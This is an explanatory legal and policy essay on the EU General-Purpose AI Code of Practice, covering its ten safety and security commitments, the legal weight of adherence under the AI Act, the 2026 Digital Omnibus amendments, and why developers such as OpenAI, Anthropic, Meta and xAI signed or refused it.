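# The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as evidence of compliance with the AI Act's systemic-risk duties

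## What does the AI Act ask of the most advanced models, and what is the Code of Practice?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments that developers of AI models can use to show they meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the Code on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies that build the most advanced models, because the Act places extra safety duties on them.

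Most of the Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies AI by what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives social scoring and CV-sorting software as examples of a banned practice and a "high-risk" use, respectively. A model that can score people, sort CVs and write poetry has no single use to classify it by, and the Act covers such models in a separate chapter.

### Which models carry systemic risk

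The EU AI Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which is a product built on it, such as a chatbot. Under the definitions that accompany the Act's *Article 55*, a model is general-purpose if it shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

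"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns) on a large dataset takes roughly this much compute. The duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it has its headquarters. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

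Some of these models also carry what the Act calls systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, harm that can spread at scale through the products built on the model. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* gives the Commission's list of the large-scale harms that providers must address: incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, offensive cyber operations, humans losing control of a model, harmful manipulation, and dangers to fundamental rights.

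A model can enter the category in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026:

- It has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a hundred times the rule of thumb for general-purpose models.
- The Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII to the EU AI Act lists the criteria, among them the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

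A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. The provider can argue in the same notification that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

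The legislators knew that compute is a proxy. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls the threshold "initial" and says it should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. Compute is presumably attractive as a measure because a provider can calculate it before training ends, when nobody can yet test the finished model. The drawback is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated as the most advanced models improve. When the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained the rule, a handful of companies had models in the category. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise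 the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. A year later, the threshold in Article 51 was still 10^25 FLOP.

### The four duties, and why they are so short

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it and to have a copyright policy, with some relief for open-source releases. Article 55(1) adds four duties for models with systemic risk, and open-source release gives no exemption from these. The provider must:

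- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of it;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures;
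- ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

That is nearly the whole text of Article 55(1). It contains no list of tests, no deadline in days for an incident report and no named security standard. It also doesn't set the level of risk at which a provider has mitigated enough, which is probably the most consequential gap. It is unclear how the duty to mitigate applies to a powerful model that a company runs only in-house, because the duty covers risks from development, but the definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models before release. The Commission's FAQ partly resolves this by counting internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

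The wording of Articles 55 and 56 suggests a reason for this brevity, though neither article states one. Evaluations have to reflect the state of the art, and techniques for testing and securing frontier models are new and change quickly. A code is easier to revise than a regulation, which only the European Parliament and the Council, the body of member-state governments, can amend. Article 56 of the EU AI Act therefore tasks the AI Office with encouraging codes of practice that specify the systemic risks, their sources, and the measures and procedures a provider should use to assess and manage them, in proportion to their severity and probability. The AI Office is also to encourage revisions as technical standards emerge. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request.

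Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite all providers of general-purpose models to help draft the code, while civil society, academia and independent experts "may support the process". There is a good case for including the companies, because they know the most about how to test their own models. But it also means that the companies under supervision contributed to the document they can use to show compliance. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules itself.

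### Who wrote the Code, and what is in it

The Code was due on 2 May 2025 and came out about ten weeks late. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months and several rounds of comments. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, according to AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows that separate working groups handled risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance for the Safety and Security chapter. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired them, with six vice-chairs.

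On 1 August 2025 the Commission published its opinion that the Code "adequately covers" the duties in the Act, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and so concerns only models with systemic risk.

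Each chapter has two levels. A commitment states a duty, and the measures under it describe how a signatory will fulfil it. The Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out in summary. In one line each, a signatory commits to:

1. **Safety and Security Framework:** write, apply and update a document on how it assesses, accepts and reduces systemic risks across its models.
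2. **Risk identification:** follow a structured process to find the systemic risks of a model, and develop scenarios for each.
3. **Risk analysis:** study each risk through research, model evaluations, risk modelling and estimates, and monitor the model after release.
4. **Risk acceptance:** set criteria for acceptable risk, and decide by them whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model.
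5. **Safety mitigations:** apply appropriate safeguards throughout the model's life, so that the risks stay acceptable.
6. **Security mitigations:** protect the model and its infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.
7. **Model Report:** report to the AI Office on the model's risks, and on how the company handled them, before placing the model on the market.
8. **Responsibility:** assign responsibility for systemic risk at all levels of the company, fund that work and promote a healthy risk culture.
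9. **Serious incidents:** track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures.
10. **Documentation:** keep records of how it carries out the chapter, and publish summaries of the Framework and Model Reports where necessary.

Some of these commitments correspond directly to duties in Article 55(1). Commitment 6 covers cybersecurity, Commitment 9 covers incidents, and Commitments 2 to 5 cover evaluation, assessment and mitigation. Article 55(1) does not name the Framework, the Model Report, the allocation of responsibility or the record-keeping. The drafters added these because the AI Office cannot supervise a company's risk management unless the company writes it down.

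The Act does not say how much mitigation is enough. Commitment 4 of the Code fills this gap by having the signatory set criteria for acceptable risk, justify them in its Framework, and apply them to its own model. The Code prescribes this procedure but leaves most of the substance of the criteria to the company.

### Dates and signatories

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page gives a timetable in three steps.

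| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties apply to providers of newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

For the first year, the Commission promised cooperation instead of penalties. It said in its FAQ that it would treat providers who adhered to the Code but had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. That year has ended, and the AI Office can now request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

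The last date in the table applies to some prominent models. In July 2025, the chairs cited OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples when explaining whom the systemic-risk duties were for. All three were on the market before the August cut-off, so their providers have until 2027 to make them comply. Models released since the cut-off do not get this extra time.

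The Commission lists the Code's signatories on its undated page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. On 9 September 2026 the list had 21 signatories. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Others include Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Pleias, ServiceNow and several smaller firms. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed.

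The number of signatories on this list is a poor guide to how many companies carry out the safety commitments. Article 56 lets providers without a systemic-risk model limit their adherence to the general duties, and the Commission's list does not show which signatories have such a model. If the drafters' assumption of 5 to 15 providers with systemic-risk models was about right, many of the 21 signatories may not currently need the Safety and Security chapter.

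Companies that follow the chapter produce a great deal of evidence: a Framework, a report on each model, test results, and records of who decided what. Nearly all of it concerns the developer's process, whereas the law aims to lower risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this gap in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They ask signatories to read every commitment in light of the objective "to assess and mitigate systemic risks", and they state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company could complete every step in good faith and still misjudge what its model can do, and a less scrupulous one could produce the documents and change nothing else. How much, then, does evidence that a developer followed the Code show about whether its models have become less dangerous?

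## What does signing the Code prove in law?

Signing the Code proves little more than that a company has told the AI Office it intends to follow the Code. Articles 55 and 56 of the Act refer to providers who "rely on" a code or "adhere" to one, and neither article mentions signing. The Code helps a company show compliance only if the company carries out the commitments. Even carrying out all of them is only evidence that the company meets the Act, and the Commission can still find that it doesn't.

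### Signing, adhering and complying

To sign the Code, a provider only has to email the AI Office a completed form signed by a senior executive or someone else with authority to bind the company, according to the European Commission's (2025) answers to questions about signing. There is no deadline, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text, so a signature presumably commits a company only to the version it signed.

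Adhering to the Code means carrying out its commitments, which takes longer than signing it. The Commission allowed for this by promising to treat signatories that had not finished as acting in good faith. Its example was the cybersecurity measures under Commitment 6, which a company could hardly have put in place in the three weeks between the Code's publication and the start of the duties.

A company complies by meeting the four duties in Article 55(1), which it can do without the Code. A signatory that leaves out a measure breaks a voluntary commitment, which is not in itself an infringement of the Act. But it can no longer use the Code as evidence on that point, and would presumably have to show another way that it met the duty behind the measure.

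A provider can use the Code as evidence only for the duties covered by the chapters it has signed. xAI signed just the Safety and Security chapter, so it can point to the Code for its duties under Article 55 but has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties in Article 53.

### How a voluntary code becomes evidence

The Code gets its role from Article 55(2). The amendments of July 2026 left the wording of that paragraph alone, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows. It gives a provider three ways to show that it meets the systemic-risk duties:

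- **A code of practice.** The provider may rely on one "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published.
- **A harmonised standard.** A provider who complies with one gets a presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duties in question.
- **Other means.** A provider who uses neither has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

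Article 56 provides the check on the first of these. As it stood in 2025, the article required the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, to assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Both endorsed the Code on 1 August 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*.

The Commission and the Board assessed the text of the Code favourably in August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply. They concluded, in effect, that a company which does what the Code describes will have addressed each duty in the Act. They did not examine whether any particular company does so, or does it well. To help establish that later, Article 56 requires the AI Office to aim for regular reports from participants on the measures they have taken and the outcomes. The Commission and the Board must also keep monitoring whether the Code achieves its objectives, so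 their favourable assessment may not be permanent.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) give the fullest official account of what adherence to the Code achieves. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they matter because the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

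In the guidelines, the Commission calls adherence "a straightforward way of demonstrating compliance". For providers who adhere, it will focus enforcement on monitoring whether they keep to the Code, and it may count adherence in their favour when it sets a fine. Providers who don't adhere have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain why those measures are enough, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. They may also face more requests for information. The gap analysis gives the Code some influence even over companies that rejected it, since the AI Office may well measure them against it.

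The focus on adherence creates some tension with the rest of the scheme. If the AI Office mostly checks whether a signatory keeps to the Code, doing so will settle most cases in practice, whatever its formal status. But the Commission has not limited itself to checking adherence. In the same guidelines, it describes its task under Article 89 as monitoring whether providers "effectively comply" with the Act, and treats adherence to codes as one part of that.

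### Neither conclusive evidence nor a presumption

The Code's opening list of objectives, which Alexander Zacherl reproduces in his online edition, states that "adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission used the same wording in July 2026 when it endorsed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content (Mondaq, 2026).

The Code's statement that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance would be true even if adherence created a presumption of conformity. Nobody may contradict conclusive evidence, so if adherence were conclusive, a signatory could end any investigation by showing that it had followed every measure. A presumption of conformity is weaker because the other side can rebut it. Once a provider shows that it meets the standard, the Commission has to show that the provider breached the duty anyway, or that the standard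 does not cover that duty.

Article 55(2) of the AI Act ties the presumption of conformity to harmonised standards and does not mention it for codes of practice. The Commission makes this distinction explicit in its guidelines, and since July 2026 the EU's legislators have done the same in recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus. According to the final text (Council of the European Union, 2026), codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

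A signatory offers its adherence to the Code as evidence that it complies with the Act. The Commission weighs this with other evidence, such as test results, incident reports or the findings of outside researchers. If the evidence conflicts, the Commission does not have to presume that the signatory complied.

Some lawyers and researchers have wrongly written that adhering to the Code creates a presumption of compliance. UGGC Avocats (2025), a French law firm, wrote on 21 July 2025 that adherence "should enable suppliers to benefit from a presumption of compliance". The Commission's guidelines, dated three days earlier, contradict this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also wrote that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume adherence demonstrates compliance. That may turn out to be how the AI Office usually behaves, but signatories have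 no legal right to it. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) is closer to the law in warning that the Code does not provide legal certainty.

Article 55(2) deals with codes and standards in consecutive sentences, so it is easy to confuse their legal effects. This mistake could harm a developer that believes the Commission would have to disprove its compliance, and so stops documenting its own reasoning once it has completed the Code's measures.

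For fines, the practical difference may be smaller than the legal one, because the Commission would presumably have to prove an infringement before fining a company, as it does in competition cases, with or without a presumption of conformity. The difference probably matters more earlier, when the AI Office asks a company to explain how it meets a duty. A company that complies with a harmonised standard could answer by citing the standard. A signatory can cite the Code, but has to be ready to be asked whether the Code's measures were enough for this model.

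### A temporary tool

The Commission calls the Code "a temporary tool" because harmonised standards are to replace it. European standardisation organisations write these standards, which gain their legal effect through publication in the EU's Official Journal. That process takes a long time, and the duties for general-purpose models were due to apply a year after the Act entered into force, so the Code serves until the standards are ready.

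No harmonised standard seems to have replaced the Code yet. When the legislators adopted the Omnibus in July 2026, they wrote that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has found adequate, which would make little sense if a standard had already ended that option. The Omnibus obliges the Commission to request new standards "without undue delay", but only for companies that must meet both the Act's rules on high-risk systems and other EU product law, such as the rules for medical devices. Articles 53, 55 and 56, as amended, set no date for a standard on general-purpose models.

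Experience with high-risk systems suggests that a standard will not come soon. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules by a year or more, partly, they said, because the standards were late. Methods for evaluating frontier models are newer and change faster than most of what those standards cover, so the Code will probably remain the main way to show compliance for several years. If the standardisation bodies don't deliver a satisfactory standard on time, the Commission can set its own technical rules, called common specifications.

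Article 55(2) lets providers rely on codes "until a harmonised standard is published", but the first standard might well cover only part of the systemic-risk duties, for instance the cybersecurity of model weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up a model). Read literally, the article would then end reliance on the Code for all four duties. The more sensible reading is that the Code keeps its role for whatever the standard does not cover, since the presumption of conformity also extends only as far as the standard does. Neither the Act nor the guidelines settles which reading is correct.

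### What the Omnibus changed

A vote on 16 June approved the Omnibus (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and its amendments entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They rewrote Article 56(6), the paragraph on assessing codes.

| | Until 26 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
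|---|---|---|
| Who assesses whether a code is adequate | The AI Office and the AI Board | The Commission, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| General validity | The Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity in the EU | The Commission no longer has this power |
| Common rules in place of an inadequate code | The Commission may adopt them | No change |

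The first change mainly affects the member states, whose Board used to share the assessment and now advises on it. It otherwise changes little, because the Act already provided that any reference to the AI Office means the Commission (see the annotated text on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

More importantly, the Commission can no longer give the Code "general validity" through an implementing act, a binding measure it adopts to apply an EU law. Article 56 never defined what the phrase would mean for a voluntary code, but it suggested that the Commission might one day extend the Code to companies that had not signed it. Companies that refuse to sign no longer have to consider that possibility. According to Recital 41, the power was removed because the Commission should have such powers only where strictly necessary, and approval was unnecessary for an instrument with so little legal effect.

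The Commission can still impose common rules on every provider under Article 56(9), but now that a code exists, it can do so only if the AI Office deems that code inadequate. The Commission would therefore have to reject the Code it endorsed in August 2025 before making binding rules this way.

The amendments removed the procedure for approving codes, but the last sentence of Article 55(2) still requires alternative means of compliance from providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code. A lawyer could argue from the literal wording that no code is now approved, and that signatories therefore also have to demonstrate alternative means. This would make the first sentence of Article 55(2) pointless, and recital 41 supports the opposite reading, so a court would probably read "approved" as "found adequate". Recital 41 cites Article 54(2) on reliance on codes, but this is almost certainly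 a mistake for Article 55(2), since Article 54(2) concerns the representatives that foreign providers appoint in the EU.

### A signatory whose model causes serious harm

Suppose a signatory carries out every measure in the Safety and Security chapter. It tests how useful a new model would be in cyberattacks, finds the risk acceptable under the criteria in its own Framework, sends the AI Office a Model Report, and releases the model. Three months later, criminals use the model to shut down hospitals in several member states.

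The Commission would probably begin by disputing that the company had adhered to the Code. Many of the Code's commitments depend on judgement. Commitment 5, for example, asks for "appropriate" safeguards, and a company may have been wrong to think its safeguards were appropriate. An investigator who finds that the company ignored a well-known way around them could conclude that it never fully adhered, in which case the Code would no longer help the company on that point.

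Even if the company followed the Code, the Commission can still argue that it breached Article 55(1). The Commission might say, for example, that the company's evaluations did not reflect the state of the art because other developers had moved on to harder tests by the time of the release, or that the company assessed the risk of cyberattacks but did too little to mitigate it. The Code's disclaimer allows this argument, and so do the guidelines, in which the Commission insists that each case needs its own assessment.

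The attack also triggers the separate duty to report serious incidents. The European Commission interprets this term broadly to include any incident or malfunction of the model that leads, even indirectly, to a harm listed in the Act, such as a person's death. A company that had done everything right before the release could still infringe the Act in the week after the attack by reporting it late.

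The Commission could not treat the harm as proof of a breach, because Article 55(1) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, not to prevent every bad outcome. Even a careful company can suffer a disaster. The attack would be a good reason to investigate and might expose a poor risk assessment, but the Commission would still have to identify what the company should have done differently.

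The Commission would also struggle to argue that the Code itself was deficient, because it published an opinion that the Code adequately covers the duties and invited companies to rely on it. A signatory could invoke the principle of legitimate expectations, under which EU courts protect those who acted on precise and unconditional assurances from an authority. This would probably fail as a complete defence, because the disclaimer in the Code's opening pages made the assurance conditional. It might work better as an argument against a fine. Article 101 of the Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent infringements, and it is hard to call a company negligent for following the procedure that the regulator recommended. Even if the Commission found negligence, it could treat adherence to the Code as a mitigating factor.

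The Commission's guidelines expressly exclude EU laws other than the AI Act, including those on liability. If the hospitals or their patients sue for damages, the judge will apply different law, and may treat adherence to the Code as a sign of reasonable care or give it no weight.

The courts have had almost no opportunity to rule on the Code's legal effect. The Commission could not fine anyone under these provisions before 2 August 2026, and a challenge to a fine usually takes years to reach a judgment. Until the Court of Justice rules, nobody can know how much weight it will give to adherence to the Code, or whether the August 2025 opinion limits what the Commission can later demand of a company that relied on that opinion.

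## Why do developers sign, and why do some refuse?

The Code has limited legal effect, but most of the best-known developers have signed it. Signing mainly gets them more predictable supervision, and it required little extra work from companies whose own safety policies already resembled the Code. Lower fines are probably a weaker reason to sign. Meta refused because it thinks the Code goes further than the Act, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted the safety chapter and refused the other two.

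### What the Commission offers signatories

The most valuable benefit of signing is probably the European Commission's promise to focus enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. A company can read the ten commitments, prepare the documents they require, and have a fair idea of what the AI Office will ask. In its invitation to providers, the Commission advertised this as "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden".

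The promise to treat signatories as acting in good faith protected them less than it sounds, because it applied while they were still putting measures in place, and the Commission could not fine anyone during the first year. In its guidelines, the Commission also offered support to every provider that expected difficulties, signatory or not, and asked them to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. That year is over, and a company that signs now can hardly argue that the Code came out only recently, as the first signatories could.

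Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with a turnover below EUR 500 million, the maximum is EUR 15 million, so a start-up could in theory be fined more than its yearly revenue. Following the Code may reduce a fine, but the Commission hasn't said in its guidelines by how much. A reduction only helps a company that the Commission has already found in breach, for instance one that followed most of the Code but reported an incident too late.

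Signatories also have their own forum, the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The European Commission says it is meant to help companies apply the Code coherently. Membership is presumably useful because many of the commitments depend on words like "appropriate", and a company on the Taskforce can learn early how the AI Office interprets them and try to influence that interpretation.

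### What a company takes on by refusing

A company that refuses to sign the Code has to justify its own measures to the AI Office, and it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models for evaluation. The European Commission explains in its answers about signing that the AI Office "will have less of an understanding" of how such a company complies.

These requests can continue throughout a model's lifecycle and cover every modification. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the Commission considers that the lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training. A company that updates its models often could therefore be answering questions more or less permanently, which would take up engineers' time as well as lawyers'.

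The law firm Jones Day (2025) told its clients that if they adopt neither the Code nor something comparable, they should expect "a more complex compliance effort" and possibly closer scrutiny from the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office's scrutiny matters far more, because the office is part of the Commission, which alone can enforce these duties.

The Commission has written that providers who don't sign "may" face more requests. The US administration considered this a penalty for refusing and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission's explanation is partly reasonable: signatories promise to send the AI Office a Framework and a report on each model, and the Office has to ask for such documents if it doesn't receive them. But that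 reason doesn't apply to a company that refuses to sign and voluntarily sends equally detailed documents. The Commission's wording leaves open whether such a company would face more requests, so the fairness of the arrangement depends on how the AI Office treats it.

### The Code as a benchmark for companies that refuse it

The Commission mentions a gap analysis against the Code only as an example of how a company could explain its compliance, so a company could in principle defend its measures without referring to the Code. This would be difficult in practice, because the Code is the only detailed account of the Article 55 duties that the Commission has declared adequate. An official judging whether a company's risk assessment is thorough enough can compare it with the steps in the Code, but would otherwise have only a single sentence in the Act to go by.

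A company that refuses to sign still has to explain how its practices compare with the Code's. If it tests its models and keeps records much as the Code describes, it only needs to say so. If it estimates some risk by a different method, it has to argue that the method works as well as the Code's. If it sends the AI Office no report before a release, it has to argue that Article 55 doesn't require one, which is a reasonable argument because the article doesn't mention such a report. Whether the company's explanations are good enough still depends on the Act.

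The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers from them that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he has seen the AI Office's supervision first-hand. If his wording is exact, the AI Office is asking for more than Article 55(2), which requires alternative means of complying with the Act, not with the chapters of a voluntary code. But this is one lawyer's summary, and his wording may be loose.

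So the Code seems to be a benchmark even for developers that don't sign it, though it isn't legally binding. Refusing therefore saves less work than it appears to. A developer that refuses still has to study the Code, and then has to write a justification that signatories don't need. But it remains free to leave out measures it considers pointless without breaking a promise.

A company could also carry out every measure without signing, but it is unclear what it would gain. It would have a decent argument for a lower fine, because the Commission ties reductions to commitments "implemented in line with" a code, which doesn't strictly require a signature. It would have no assurance of lighter supervision. The Commission ties its focused enforcement to adherence, which doesn't strictly require a signature either, but it promises "increased trust" to those who sign, and its invitation offers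 streamlined compliance to "providers who sign the Code".

### What the companies have said

On 11 July 2025, the day after the Code came out, OpenAI announced its decision to sign. In an update that day to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), the company wrote that it would use the Code to demonstrate compliance and that signing reflected its commitment to "continuity, reliability, and trust" as the rules took effect.

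A longer announcement, OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, made the signature conditional on the AI Board's approval of the text and was mostly about business. EU countries were among OpenAI's largest markets. The company had applied to join consortiums for the EU's "AI gigafactories", a programme of very large data centres, and wanted partnerships with European governments. It called the Code "a springboard" for its infrastructure campaign. These plans gave OpenAI an obvious interest in good relations with Brussels, and it came close to saying so. A year later, in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have been the first US company to sign and gave a reason closer to the Commission's own, that clear rules give companies "the certainty to keep building".

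Anthropic wrote more about risk. It argued that frontier developers should have to document how they identify, assess and mitigate risks, including catastrophic ones from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that the Code establishes this as a baseline. Its other main reason was flexibility. It wanted a Code that could change because it regarded the industry's methods for assessing systemic risks as still under development, and it had revised its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safeguards for increasingly capable models, several times in nearly two years. Its support was conditional on the EU implementing the Act and the Code thoughtfully. It also made an economic case, citing an analysis that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s.

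A company can sign the Code despite having reservations about it. Google signed while warning that the Act and the Code risked slowing AI in Europe. It objected in particular to departures from EU copyright law, "steps that slow approvals" and requirements that might expose trade secrets.

Meta made much the same complaint about Europe's competitiveness but refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He objected that the Code creates legal uncertainties for developers and contains measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". PPC Land also quoted his prediction that the rules would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe and hold back European companies that want to build on it.

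The objection about scope has some merit, since the drafters added the Framework and the Model Report themselves. But a code that only repeated the Act would have been useless. The complaint about legal uncertainty is harder to follow, because a company that refuses to sign knows less about what the AI Office will accept. It would make sense if Meta feared that the AI Office might later hold it to a broad reading of a vague commitment. Kaplan's prediction about throttling is an objection to the Act itself. He supported it with a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on implementation. Refusing the Code doesn't release Meta from the Act, so the refusal was probably in part a protest.

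xAI divided the Code. "xAI supports AI safety", the company declared in a statement quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and it would therefore sign the Safety and Security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach.

xAI accepted the safety chapter, which was written for the few companies with the most advanced models, and rejected the chapters written for all providers. By its own account, xAI cares about safety and dislikes the rest of the code. The safety chapter may also have required fewer changes to how xAI works than the copyright chapter. Both explanations could be true, and its statement doesn't show how much each contributed.

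### How much are the lower fines worth?

A rough calculation shows how much the fines could matter to a large developer. The inputs are all invented, because the Commission has published no probabilities or scale of reductions.

A company with a worldwide turnover of EUR 20 billion faces a maximum fine of 3% of that, or EUR 600 million. Suppose that each year it would run a 5% risk of a EUR 200 million fine if it did not sign, and a 3% risk of a EUR 140 million fine if it signed and followed the Code.

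| | Not signed | Signed and following the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fine in a given year | 5% | 3% |
| Size of the fine | EUR 200 million | EUR 140 million |
| Expected cost per year | EUR 10 million | EUR 4.2 million |

The expected saving from signing is EUR 5.8 million a year, about 0.03% of turnover. It would remain small relative to turnover even if fines were much larger. If the Commission fined a non-signatory the maximum of EUR 600 million and gave a signatory the same 30% reduction, their expected costs would be EUR 30 million and EUR 12.6 million, a difference of less than 0.1% of turnover.

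Whether EUR 5.8 million justifies signing depends on how much more it costs to follow the Code than to comply with the Act another way. If a specialist costs EUR 200,000 a year (another invented figure), the saving pays for 29 of them. Considering only fines, a company that needed 50 extra people solely because of the Code would lose money by signing. A company that already ran most of the tests and wrote most of the documents might need five. A company that refuses to sign also needs staff to write its gap analysis and answer the AI Office's questions.

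The calculation probably also overstates the benefit of signing. A careful company is less likely to be fined whether or not it signs, so part of the drop from 5% to 3% might come from conduct it could have chosen without signing.

If signing saves this little in fines, developers must be deciding mostly for other reasons. One is the burden of supervision. In this example, a company that hasn't signed is fined once in twenty years on average, but it could receive requests for information every year. Answering them is a modest but nearly certain burden, and it falls partly on the engineers a developer can least spare.

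Legal certainty could be worth more than either, because the Commission has harsher measures than fines. It can also ask a provider to add safeguards or to recall a model from the market. If the same company earned EUR 4 billion a year from its models in the EU, losing one month of sales would cost it about EUR 330 million, well over the assumed fine. Signing doesn't rule out a recall, but a company that knows what its supervisor expects is less likely to discover a serious disagreement after the release. OpenAI's stress on continuity and Google's worry about slow approvals both fit this explanation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned fines when announcing its decision, but this is weak evidence, because a company has little reason to advertise that it is thinking about them.

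Reputation is the hardest of these factors to estimate in money, and it can favor signing for some developers and refusing for others. For OpenAI, a single government contract could be worth more than the entire expected saving on fines. For an American company that cares more about its standing in Washington, the US administration's criticism of the Code was a reason not to sign. Meta's refusal at least shows that a very large developer could decline the same offer.

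### What a signature says about a developer

The right to withdraw at any time makes a signature a weaker promise, because a company could stay while the commitments were easy to meet and leave when one of them threatened to delay an important release. A company that left would still have its duties under the Act, but it would lose the Commission's more favourable treatment and its name would disappear from the public list. This might be enough to stop a prominent developer from leaving casually, but probably not an obscure one.

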